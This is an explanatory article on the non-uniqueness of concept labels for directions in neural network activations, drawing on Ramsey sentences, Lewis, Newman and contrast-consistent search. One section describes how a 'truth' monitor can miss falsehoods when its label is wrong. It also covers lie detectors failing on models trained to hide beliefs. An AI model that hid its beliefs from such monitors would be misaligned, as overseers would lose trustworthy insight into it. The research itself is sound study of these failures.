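# Non-uniqueness of interpretability labels for distributed representations in neural networks

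## Directions, labels and concepts defined together

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Researchers often name the patterns they find inside a network. For example, they might name a pattern "truth" if it is stronger for true sentences than for false ones, and name other patterns for negation or for refusing a request. Such a name is non-unique when another name fits the evidence equally well. Concepts defined in terms of each other, such as "true" and "false", are especially prone to this problem, because their definitions describe how the concepts relate but may not determine which pattern in the network corresponds to which concept.

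### Activations and directions

A neural network is a stack of layers, each containing many simple units called neurons. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes a neuron as taking a weighted sum of its inputs and passing the result through an activation function. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's prediction errors. The number a neuron produces for a given input is called its activation. The word also refers to the full list of numbers a layer produces. A layer of 4,000 neurons turns each input into 4,000 numbers, which mark a point in a space with 4,000 axes, one per neuron.

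The simplest way to store concepts in such a layer would be to give each its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation and note that it is easy to understand because the network's structure mirrors that of the knowledge in it. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many neurons represents each concept, and each neuron takes part in the patterns of many concepts. One advantage, according to Hinton in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, is that when training changes the weights to add knowledge about one concept, the change carries over to concepts with similar patterns, so the network generalizes automatically.

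Trained networks look mostly distributed. Freiesleben reviewed the evidence that single neurons stand for human concepts and found it very weak. These neurons often respond only weakly to the concept, and removing them does not remove the related abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the converse problem, in which one neuron often responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts.

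For example, a layer of two neurons in a network that reads weather reports could represent temperature and humidity across both neurons. Hot and humid each count as +1, and cold and dry each count as −1. Neuron 1 computes temperature plus humidity, and neuron 2 computes temperature minus humidity.

| Report | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 + neuron 2 | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
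| hot, humid | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| hot, dry | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| cold, humid | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| cold, dry | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Neuron 1 gives 0 both for a hot dry day and for a cold humid one, so its value alone doesn't determine the temperature. Neuron 2 likewise gives 0 for both of the other two reports. The sum of the two neurons is 2 on every hot day and −2 on every cold day. This sum measures how far the activation extends along the direction (1, 1), the diagonal between the two neurons' axes. A direction is a vector φ in activation space, and we read any direction by computing the projection φᵀh(x), the sum of the entry-by-entry products of φ and the activation h(x). For the hot dry day, this is 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2.

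The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions in a network's activation space. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which directions are the best way to represent every concept, from a weak version, in which this is true of some concepts. The weak version has good support. Researchers can read many concepts off a layer with simple linear classifiers (probes), and can change a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations. There are also clear counterexamples, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings.

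### Vehicle, content and label

Interpretability papers often use the word "feature" for two different things. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known papers. In one paper, features are things inside the network that weights connect, and a few lines later they are things in the picture, such as dogs' heads. The essay separates the two meanings using philosophy's distinction between the vehicle, the thing inside the network that does the representing, and the content, the thing outside that it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

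In the weather example, the vehicle is the direction (1, 1) and the content is temperature. A label is the human concept name that a researcher attaches to the direction. If the researcher labels (1, 1) "summer", the label is wrong, but the vehicle and its content don't change. A labeling is a complete assignment of such names to a set of directions.

There is no settled account of what gives a vehicle, such as a direction, one content rather than another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists as candidates its relation to the inputs, the outputs, the training examples, or the other vehicles in the network. Freiesleben's working test draws on the first two. Under this test, a part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's effect on the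 prediction. Many published labels are based only on the activation condition.

Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that language models also carry some content in the distances between activations, which their attention heads (the parts that relate one word's position to another's) compute and use. A correct labeling of directions can therefore still leave out part of what the network represents.

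### Concepts that define one another

Concepts are mutually defined when their definitions refer to one another, so that none can be fixed alone. For example, "hot" can be defined as the opposite of "cold", and "cold" as the opposite of "hot". These definitions help someone who already knows one of the words, but someone who knows neither learns only that the two are opposites.

For the two neurons, the natural reading of "opposite" is that two directions point exactly opposite ways, as (1, 1) and (−1, −1) do. Calling (1, 1) "hot" and (−1, −1) "cold" satisfies the definition, and so does swapping the labels. A swap that leaves every stated relation intact is called a symmetry. But the directions (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which represent humidity, are also opposites, so a researcher who had only the activations and the sentence "hot is the opposite of cold" could label any of these four directions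 "hot".

A sentence is true exactly when its negation is false, so negation relates the concepts "true" and "false". In a post for a team in the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, Hänni proposed using such relations to find concepts in networks. The method is to write down the relations that a set of concepts satisfies, then search the model for features that satisfy them. This resembles Ramsification, a way of stating a theory by its relations alone, and is attractive when there are no labeled examples of what a model takes to be true.

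Contrast-consistent search, the method that inspired the proposal, uses two versions of a yes/no question, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It searches for a direction whose readings on the two versions, converted to probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, sum to one and stay away from one half. The first condition is the negation rule, and the second excludes the trivial solution in which every answer gets 0.5.

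Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that these two requirements do very little to distinguish truth from other properties. Any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether the question mentions an animal, can satisfy both perfectly. If the reading on the "Yes" version is 1 when the property holds and 0 when it does not, and the reading on the "No" version is the reverse, the two always add to one and are never near one half. The relation by itself therefore gives no reason to expect truth. The theorem does not show that a network has a direction with these readings or that a search would find it, which depends on the network and the search procedure. Even with the right direction, the method cannot tell its "true" end from its "false" end. Its inventors compared the readings with known answers and chose the orientation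 that agreed with more than half of them.

### Three separate questions

Talk of "finding the truth direction" runs together three questions, and the answer can be non-unique at each.

One question is which directions to label. The weather network's activations do not settle this, since any two independent directions in the plane can describe every point in it. The architecture sometimes helps. Barez and colleagues point out that certain hidden layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special. In the residual stream, the running total to which the parts of a language model add their results, no axis is special. The survey also warns that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures in the model that affect refusal. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums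 of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, produce finer or coarser sets of directions depending on the experimenter's settings.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and different decompositions of a network may likewise serve different purposes. This is a fair point about explanation, but the choice of decomposition still has consequences. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that under this kind of ambiguity, the same intervention on a "concept" produces different changes in the network, so two teams that both increase "temperature" may be changing the network in different ways.

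Once the directions are known, each must still be matched to a concept. Hänni imagines having a complete list of a model's features. The list would still not show which feature detects dog snouts, or whether any does. Swapping "hot" and "cold" is an error of this kind, as is confusing temperature with humidity. Mutual definitions can fail to expose these errors, because a wrong assignment can satisfy all of them.

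Once a concept's direction and content are settled, it still has to be put into words. "Hot", "warm" and "above 25 degrees" might all be reasonable descriptions of the upper end of (1, 1), but they differ in how closely they match what the network responds to. The choice of vocabulary can also greatly affect how many units share a description. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) described the 512 units of an image classifier. When each description was a single term, only 42% of the concepts used belonged to just one unit, and a concept appeared 2.61 times on average. For the same units, the share rose to 97% with logical combinations of up to three terms, and to 100% with ten. A long description can be unique to one unit and still be wrong.

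There may also be no good word for what a direction represents. Barez and colleagues count any distinct, reusable unit of information as a concept, whether or not people have a name for it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes an older case from text analysis in which people gave meaningful labels to arbitrary clusters of words.

### When the label on a monitor is wrong

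Suppose a monitor reads the direction labeled "true" in a language model and raises an alarm when the model asserts something it encodes as false. Suppose also that the direction actually represents what the speaker believes. A consistent speaker who believes a sentence disbelieves its negation, so the negation rule still holds. The speakers in encyclopedia text are nearly always right, so the readings there also match the facts. But when the model writes in the voice of someone who is sincerely mistaken, the monitor reports the false statement as "true" and raises no alarm.

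Farquhar and colleagues produced a version of this error. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, a set of film reviews and used contrast-consistent search and two other methods that use no labels to look for the positive/negative distinction in its activations. On plain prompts, the methods recovered the sentiment of the reviews. The researchers then presented a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The same methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the reviews. With an instruction-tuned model, the prompt had to present Alice's opinion much more insistently before the result was as clear. In a subtler experiment, the researchers described Alice's views only in general terms and trained contrast-consistent probes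 that differed only in their random starting values. On the affected items, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion.

These searches had no labeled examples. Probes trained with labels do better on ordinary tests. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction once, on Qwen3-32B, and applied it unchanged inside 15 models on 200 new statements. A true statement scored higher than a false one in 94 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model. This is strong evidence that the direction represents something closely tied to truth, but weaker evidence that it represents truth rather than a close rival, because distinguishing them requires inputs on which the two differ. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* similarly argues that testing whether sentiment and topic vary independently requires cases in which only one of them changes.

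Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for such cases in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and compared falsehoods the character would have believed (such as that a luminiferous aether carries light) with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, training Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers raised the scores of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, so the direction does not simply track the speaker's beliefs. But for all 15 characters, the scores shifted in favor of the believed falsehoods relative to the rejected ones, which would not be expected if the direction tracked only truth. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

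*Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on Qwen2.5-7B after the model's first answer, froze it, and tracked its reading after the user spoke again. The reading moved with whichever answer the model kept, so another candidate label, such as "the answer I am standing by", would fit at least as well as "true". Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs at odds with what they say. The detectors that read activations scored much lower on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie, and Cooney concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

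## Writing mutual definitions as a Ramsey sentence

A new scientific theory often introduces several terms together and explains each by its relations to the others, as thermodynamics does with "temperature" and "entropy". In his 1929 essay "Theories", published in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed replacing such terms with variables. Philosophers call a theory rewritten this way a Ramsey sentence.

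### From new terms to variables

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, set out the construction in steps that carry over to networks. Take a theory that introduces n new terms, t₁ to tₙ. Lewis calls these T-terms and calls all the other words O-terms. The O-terms are the old words, which people understood before the theory came along. They may come from mathematics, everyday speech or another science, and they need not describe anything observable. Write the whole theory as one long sentence T(t₁, …, tₙ), then replace each new term with a variable, which gives T(x₁, …, xₙ). Finally, put "there exist" in front:

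∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ)

This is the Ramsey sentence. It contains only old words, and it is true if at least one list of n things stands in the relations that the theory describes. Such a list is called a realizer. Its order matters because the first name goes to the first thing in the list, the second name to the second thing, and so on.

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) illustrated the idea with a detective who reconstructs a murder in a country house. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the Ugandan gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard these three names before, so they know about X, Y and Z only from the story. The detective could have begun with "There exist X, Y and Z such that" and explained the murder just as well.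 If the listeners discover that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they can conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

The old words provide most of the information that identifies the culprits. "X, Y and Z conspired" is true of many trios, and the details about Uganda, the attic and the billiard room narrow them down. Old words can also narrow down the directions in the two-neuron weather network. "Hot is the opposite of cold" becomes ∃x₁∃x₂ (x₁ = −x₂), where the variables range over directions. Among the four weather directions, four ordered pairs make this true, one starting with each direction. We can then add a clause in old words, which says that readings for "hot" are higher on a report of sunburn than on a report of frost. In this example, both reports describe dry days, so the activations are (0, 2) for sunburn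 and (−2, 0) for frost.

| Candidate for "hot" | Reading on sunburn | Reading on frost | Satisfies the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | −2 | yes |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | 2 | no |
| (1, −1) | −2 | −2 | no |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 | no |

The enlarged theory has a single realizer, with (1, 1) as "hot" and (−1, −1) as "cold".

Lewis credits Ramsey with observing that a theory and its Ramsey sentence imply exactly the same sentences without the new terms, so replacing those terms with variables loses no predictions. As a result, when several labelings realize the same definitions, every prediction that follows from the definitions is true under each of them, and checking those predictions cannot show which labeling is right.

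### Why circular definitions do no harm

Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, examines two definitions that depend on each other. Red is the surface property that typically causes the experience of red in people who look at things that have it. The experience of red is the inner state that looking at red things typically causes. Lewis accepts both statements as true but notes that they are almost useless as definitions for someone who understands neither term.

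The remedy, which he attributes mainly to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, is to solve for both terms together. We look for a pair (X, Y) such that X is a surface property, Y is an inner state, and X typically causes Y in people who look at things with X. This description uses neither "red" nor "experience of red". Similarly, in the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, each unknown depends on the other, but we can find the solution (7, 3) without knowing either number first.

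A system of equations can also have several solutions. If the second equation is xy = 21 instead, both (7, 3) and (3, 7) work, because swapping x and y changes neither equation. Lewis found the same problem with colors. Green and the experience of green fit the description just as well as red and the experience of red, and so does every other matching pair. Defining n colors at once allows even more solutions, since their names can go to any list of n matching pairs.

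Lewis's solution was to add examples, such as "red is the color of pillar boxes". Like the sunburn clause, these examples use old words. They help only people who share the examples, and Lewis points out that postboxes are green in Ballybunnion and blue in New Haven.

### One realizer, none or several

Carnap divided a theory into two parts. The Ramsey sentence is the factual part. The other part, which Lewis calls the Carnap sentence, concerns only the meaning of the new terms:

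∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ) → T(t₁, …, tₙ)

In words, if anything realizes the theory, the things named t₁ to tₙ do. The Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence together are logically equivalent to the original theory. When there is exactly one realizer, the Carnap sentence gives each term the right reference. When there are several, the terms name the members of one of them, but the sentence does not determine which one.

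In 1970 Lewis set the stricter requirement that a theory T have exactly one realizer. He saw no non-arbitrary way to choose among several, and no reason scientists should not hope for a single one. On his account, tᵢ means "the i-th member of the unique realizer of T". If T has no realizer, or more than one, its terms name nothing and the theory is false.

The philosopher John Winnie offered a proof that scientific theories cannot have unique realizers. Lewis accepted the proof but replied that it allows some old words to change their meaning when they apply to new entities. If "bigger than" keeps its ordinary meaning even between two newly posited particles, most of the extra realizers disappear. This reply matters for networks because words such as "opposite" have no agreed meaning for directions. A researcher who writes x₁ = −x₂ has given "opposite" a meaning. If the researcher instead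 accepts any relation that fits, the definition excludes almost nothing. This problem is close to an objection Newman raised in 1928, which *Ramsey sentence theorem (two-sorted)* (2012) tries to make precise.

Lewis also proposed a test of his account against Carnap's. Suppose the detective's listeners learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and equally true of Green, White and Scarlet. Lewis expected them to call the story false, which would support his account, whereas calling it true would support Carnap's. He had allowed in the earlier paper that if people cannot decide, the two accounts are rival proposals for how to use the words. For a monitor that reads a direction labelled "true", Lewis's stricter proposal seems better, because an alarm cannot depend on a label that names one of two directions without specifying which.

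Requiring an exact fit would be too strict, however. If the detective said Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was 11:37, the story is true of no one but still recognizably about Plum, Peacock and Mustard. In the 1972 paper, Lewis assigns the names to the nearest realizer, provided it is near enough and no other is equally near. For everyday psychology, he built this tolerance into the theory. A set of inner states counts as a realizer if it satisfies most of the commonplaces about beliefs, pains and desires, so a few of them can be false.

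Katherine Bedard argued in 1993 that when there are several realizers, the terms are indeterminate. A statement is then true if it is true under every realizer, false if it is false under every realizer, and otherwise neither. By 1997 Lewis was inclined to say that the terms name nothing if the realizers differ greatly, but are harmlessly indeterminate if the realizers are nearly alike, as color words are in borderline cases.

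This compromise suits directions well. If two searches return directions 5 degrees apart, and their readings agree on nearly every input, it makes little practical difference which one a researcher labels "true". If the searches return v and −v, one labeling counts a sentence as true exactly when the other counts it as false. A researcher can then safely make only statements that hold under both labelings, such as "these two sentences have opposite truth values".

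### Searching a network for realizers

Hänni saw two problems with using Ramsification to find meanings. It does not specify which meanings are allowed, and some convoluted meaning will probably satisfy any theory. To address both, Hänni proposed searching only among the features that a trained network has learned, because a network trained to perform a task probably contains many reasonable concepts.

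The framework treats every concept as a function of the network's inputs. Truth, for instance, assigns a number to each sentence. A feature is also a function of the inputs, one that is simple to compute from the activations, such as the projection φᵀh(x). A labeling m then gives each concept c a feature m(c). The researcher turns the relations between the concepts into a loss L, a number that is small when the functions satisfy the relations and grows as they violate them. The search looks for the labeling that minimizes

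L(m(c₁), …, m(cₙ)).

The Ramsey sentence corresponds to the claim that some labeling satisfies the relations perfectly. A labeling with a small loss is a near-realizer.

Nobody has a complete list of a large network's features, so Hänni suggests searching a continuous set of "prefeatures", most of which are not real features. For the language model GPT-J, the set could contain every function σ(θᵀh(x) + b), where h(x) is the last layer's activation at the end of the text x, θ is a direction, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Because the set is continuous, the researcher can search it by gradient descent, which changes θ and b in small steps that reduce the loss.

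The post proposes relations for many other concepts. One comes from the rule of inference called modus ponens: if "A" and "if A then B" are both true, "B" cannot be false. With truth values t between 0 and 1, a researcher can write this as

t(A) · t(if A then B) · (1 − t(B)) = 0

and add the square of the left side to the loss. A game-playing network that plans ahead should contain a value for the current situation that equals the highest value among the options it considers. A network that predicts the motion of a physical system might contain quantities that stay constant over time but differ between random states, such as energy and momentum. Hänni suspects that a search for these would return mixtures. If two quantities are constant, so is any weighted sum of them, and the stated relations give no reason to prefer the ones in physics textbooks.

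These were proposals, and Hänni reports that the team had run none of the new experiments and that the framework might lead to nothing in practice. The post also points out a serious weakness in one of its own examples, the search for a model's preferences. The relations in this case are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, four conditions on choices between lotteries. Anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility u. A lottery that gives outcome A with probability q and outcome B otherwise then has the utility

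u(lottery) = q · u(A) + (1 − q) · u(B).

But the expectation of any random variable has this property. Suppose the prizes are two holidays, one with 10 mm of rain and one with 60 mm. An even chance of each has an expected rainfall of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 35 mm. A feature that represents expected rainfall satisfies the equation but doesn't measure what the model prefers. Hänni suggests prompting or fine-tuning the model to make preferences more prominent in its processing. This might help a search find the right feature, but the wrong ones would still satisfy the axioms.

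### The two loss terms of contrast-consistent search

One search of this kind already existed. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search and tested it on six language models. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the method records the model's activations on the "Yes" and "No" versions and subtracts the average activation for each answer word, so that the search does not simply find the difference between the two words. A probe σ(θᵀh + b) converts the results into the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Gradient descent then adjusts θ and b to minimize the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions:

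consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term expresses the negation rule, and the confidence term pushes the smaller probability towards zero.

Suppose the probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 for the cat question. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. The method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get 0.85, so its answer is "Yes".

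Now swap "true" and "false". Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every probability p into 1 − p, so the readings become 0.1 and 0.8 and the answer becomes "No". The consistency term is still 0.01, but the confidence term falls to 0.1² = 0.01. The published loss is therefore not exactly symmetric unless p⁺ and p⁻ sum to one. It penalizes a probe more for calling both versions true than for calling both false, although the two errors are equally bad. Averaging the confidence term with its mirror image removes this quirk:

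symmetrized confidence = ½ [min(p⁺, p⁻)² + min(1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²]

| Readings | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Published confidence | Published loss | Symmetrized loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| "True" and "false" swapped | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.035 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both versions true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
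| Both versions false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The tie holds for any readings. Replacing p with 1 − p leaves the square in the consistency term unchanged and swaps the two halves of the symmetrized confidence term, so every probe has a mirror image with the same loss and the opposite answers. The quirk in the published version does not determine which orientation is right either, since the readings (0.2, 0.9), which also imply "No", have the same published loss as (0.9, 0.2).

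Under Lewis's 1972 rule, "true" has no reference if two realizers come equally near to fitting the definitions, so something else has to break the tie. Burns and colleagues used the known answers to do this, and their average accuracy of 71.2% over ten datasets and five of the models was obtained with that help. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% after calibration, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%.

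An appendix to the paper describes a way to tell which side is true without labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" on opposite sides. One of them must be false, so "cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" is also false, and the side where the probe puts it is the false side. This requires a model that evaluates conjunctions, and Burns and colleagues present it only as possible in principle. It works because "and" is an old term with a fixed meaning. If "and" and "or" were also new terms, a researcher could swap them along with "true" and "false", and the truth tables relating the four would still hold.

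Some added relations do not distinguish the original labeling from the swapped one. After the swap, the left side of the modus ponens equation becomes (1 − t(A)) · (1 − t(if A then B)) · t(B). With values of 0 and 1, this product is nonzero only if "A" and "if A then B" are both false. In standard logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true, so the product is always 0 and the swapped labeling also satisfies the rule.

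### Choices before the search

Before running such a search, a researcher has to choose the concepts, the relations between them, the features to search, and how much error to tolerate. These choices affect how many realizers the search can find.

Adding concepts can increase ambiguity. With the four weather directions, "hot is the opposite of cold" has four realizers. Adding "humid is the opposite of dry" raises the number to eight, even if the four concepts must have different directions. The network must also represent the concepts. Burns and colleagues note that their method needs a model that can and does evaluate whether its input is true.

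There is no rule for choosing the relations. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, says the main puzzle about theoretical definitions is that nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong in them. Lewis pointed out that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizers but more likely to have none. Hänni prefers short lists, arguing that if a few relations are enough to find a concept, it must be natural for the model. This argument requires the relations to single out one feature, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that the relations used in contrast-consistent search do not.

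The relations must also hold for the inputs the researcher uses. Everyday language blurs "A and B" with "A implies B", so Hänni suggests using a curated set of sentences, such as combinations of claims about the heights of famous buildings. The philosopher Wright also argues that defining "true" by Ramsification requires first determining that the theory introducing the word is true. This problem is less serious when searching a network, because the researcher already understands "true" and uses the relations only to find a direction.

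Whoever writes the Ramsey sentence must also decide whether its relations concern only the features' values or also their causes and effects. Lewis's roles are causal, as in the detective's account of who gave whom the lead pipe, whereas the two terms of contrast-consistent search constrain only values. Hänni also raises this doubt about the framework, asking whether a feature for "planet" should also stand in the right relations to "star" and "gravity" in the model's computation.

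The search space can matter as much as the definitions. The sunburn clause left one candidate for "hot" because the list had only four directions. An arbitrary direction (a, b) reads 2b on sunburn and −2a on frost, so the clause holds whenever a + b > 0, and a search of the whole plane would leave half of all directions as candidates. Shortening the list excludes more wrong answers but may also omit the right one.

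Lewis's conditions on near-realizers suggest reporting both the loss of the best labeling and the gap between that loss and the loss of the best labeling that gives different answers. The total loss alone can be misleading. With ten relations, a total of 0.1 could come from ten violations of 0.01 or from a single violation of 0.1. Lewis's rule for everyday psychology would accept the second labeling, because most of the relations are true of it. Burns and colleagues ran their optimization ten times for each test and kept the run with the lowest loss. Comparing the answers of the discarded runs with those of the run they kept would show whether a labeling with different answers had almost as low a loss.

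## Ruling out trivial fits

A definition fits a network trivially if some labeling would satisfy it whatever the network had learned. Finding such a labeling then provides no evidence about the network. The mathematician Max Newman described this problem in 1928 in his criticism of Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*. The same problem arises whenever a researcher leaves too much of a definition unspecified.

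### Newman's objection to Russell

Russell held that we know both the qualities and the structure of our own perceptions, but only the structure of the physical world beyond them. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explained structure with a map that has a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. The people and the dots have the same structure because we can pair each person with a dot so that two people know each other exactly when a line joins their dots. Someone who sees only the map learns this structure, but nothing else about the people or what kind of relation the lines stand for.

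If structure is all we know, every claim about the physical world has the form "There is a relation R such that these things have structure W with respect to R." Newman's argument shows how little this says:

1. Draw a map of W, with n dots and lines between some of them.
2. Take any n things and pair each one with a different dot, in any way at all.
3. Let R hold between two things exactly when a line joins their dots.
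4. The things now have structure W with respect to R.

These steps work for any n things, so the claim establishes only how many there are. For example, the 1,000 features in a layer have the structure of a particular 1,000-person family tree under some relation, but so do any other 1,000 features.

A defender of Russell could object that R is only a list of pairs. Newman called such relations "fictitious" and considered restricting the claim to real ones. He took four objects named a, α, β and γ, and a structure in which the only links are between the first and each of the others. The list "a and α, a and β, a and γ" has this structure, but so does the relation "their names come from different alphabets", which is trivial but not a mere list. We can construct a similar relation for any structure, so the defender has to say that R must be important as well as real. Newman replied that we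 cannot compare the importance of relations when all we know is which things they link.

Russell accepted the criticism. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, quote a letter in which he told Newman that he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point for myself". He added that he had always assumed that one relation we can perceive, a kind of overlap in space and time, also links our perceptions to unperceived events. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter. Newman had suggested a similar amendment, under which a structural claim has content if it concerns a definite relation that we already understand.

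In the weather network, when "opposite" means x₁ = −x₂, four ordered pairs of the four weather directions realize "hot is the opposite of cold". If "opposite" is also a variable, the sentence requires only that some symmetric relation hold between two directions, so all 12 ordered pairs of different directions realize it.

### Ramsey sentences and shuffled names

Lewis's detective turned three names into variables but kept relation words such as "gave" and "conspired". Newman's objection applies when the relation words become variables too. Ketland's example in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* is the theory that moments of time, ordered by "before", have the same structure as the real numbers ordered by size. If "moment" and "before" both become variables, the theory becomes the claim that some things have this structure under some relation. That claim is true if the world contains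 at least as many things as there are real numbers, whether or not time has this order.

Demopoulos and Friedman concluded in 1985 that if a theory is consistent and its observable consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence follows from mathematics alone, provided that there are the right number of things. They objected that this turns physics into mathematics. For instance, whether matter consists of atoms is a question about structure, but physicists needed evidence to answer it.

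Ketland found the claim almost right and worked out the exact condition. A model of a theory is a structure in which the theory is true. The Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model that

- matches the observable part of the world, and
- contains as many unobservable things as the world does.

If the Ramsey sentence is true, the relations that make it true turn the world itself into such a model. Conversely, given such a model, we can pair its observable things with real ones so that the observations match, and pair its unobservable things with real ones in any way, because there are equally many. Carrying the model's relations across these pairings gives relations among real things that make the theory true. Demopoulos and Friedman's version needed correcting because true observable consequences do not guarantee a matching model. Ketland's counterexample is a theory that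 adds a truth predicate to arithmetic. All its consequences about numbers are true, but it has no model in which the numbers are the ordinary ones.

This proof depends on Ketland's decision to turn relations between observable and unobservable things into variables as well. He remarked that he had seen no explicit discussion of the issue. In a network, the corresponding relation links an input to a direction, as in "φ has reading 2 on the hot dry report". A researcher can compute this reading, so it need not be a variable. If it stays fixed, the arbitrary pairing in the proof no longer works, because directions with different readings are not interchangeable.

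In *Reason, Truth and History*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1981) applies a similar argument to ordinary words. Suppose an interpretation gives a meaning to every predicate in a language, and at least one predicate is true of some things but not others in some possible world. Putnam proves that there is then a second interpretation that disagrees with the first but makes the same sentences true in every possible world. For example, "cat" could refer to cherries and "mat" to trees in any world that has both a cat on a mat and a cherry on a tree. With suitable choices for the remaining worlds, "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same worlds as under the original interpretation.

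The basic construction permutes the objects and reinterprets every predicate to match. (The theorem needs an exception for some finite cases, because no permutation changes the identity relation.) In the weather network, we can swap the directions that "hot" and "humid" name and keep the other two names fixed. "Hot" then names (1, −1), and "cold" still names (−1, −1). To keep "hot is the opposite of cold" true, we reinterpret "opposite" as the relation that links (1, −1) with (−1, −1) and (1, 1) with (−1, 1). Under the usual meaning of "opposite", the sentence would be false, because the directions for "hot" and "cold" are now at right angles.

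There are 24 ways to give four names to four directions, and all of them satisfy "hot is the opposite of cold" and "humid is the opposite of dry" if the meaning of "opposite" can change. If "opposite" always means x₁ = −x₂, only the eight labelings from the previous section satisfy both.

### Arbitrary features with zero loss

Contrast-consistent search fixes its relation by requiring the readings on the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question to add to one, which anyone can check. But it leaves open which function produces them. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if this function can be anything, the loss doesn't rule out any yes/no feature.

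Their Theorem 1 begins with any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. Define a probe with the readings

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q).

This probe has zero loss, and its answer to every question is h(q). To prove it, substitute the readings into the two terms of the loss:

consistency = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

confidence = min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0

The second line holds because h(q) is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers is 0. The method's answer is h(q), because it is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which both equal h(q).

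For example, take the questions "Are cats mammals?", "Is Paris in Italy?", "Is 7 a prime number?" and "Do snakes have legs?" A yes/no feature assigns one of two values to each question, so there are 2⁴ = 16 features. The feature "the correct answer is yes" gives yes, no, yes, no, and the feature "the question mentions an animal" gives yes, no, no, yes. By the theorem, each of these features has a zero-loss probe, and so does each of the other 14, most of which have no obvious description except their list of values.

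Real probes don't reach zero loss, since σ never outputs exactly 0 or 1. Theorem 2 shows that, for unrestricted probes, any feature can still achieve a loss as low as truth can. Given any probe p and any target feature g, we can construct a new probe by replacing both of p's readings with one minus their value on each question where p's answer disagrees with g, and keeping the other readings unchanged. The new probe gives the answers in g and has the same loss as p.

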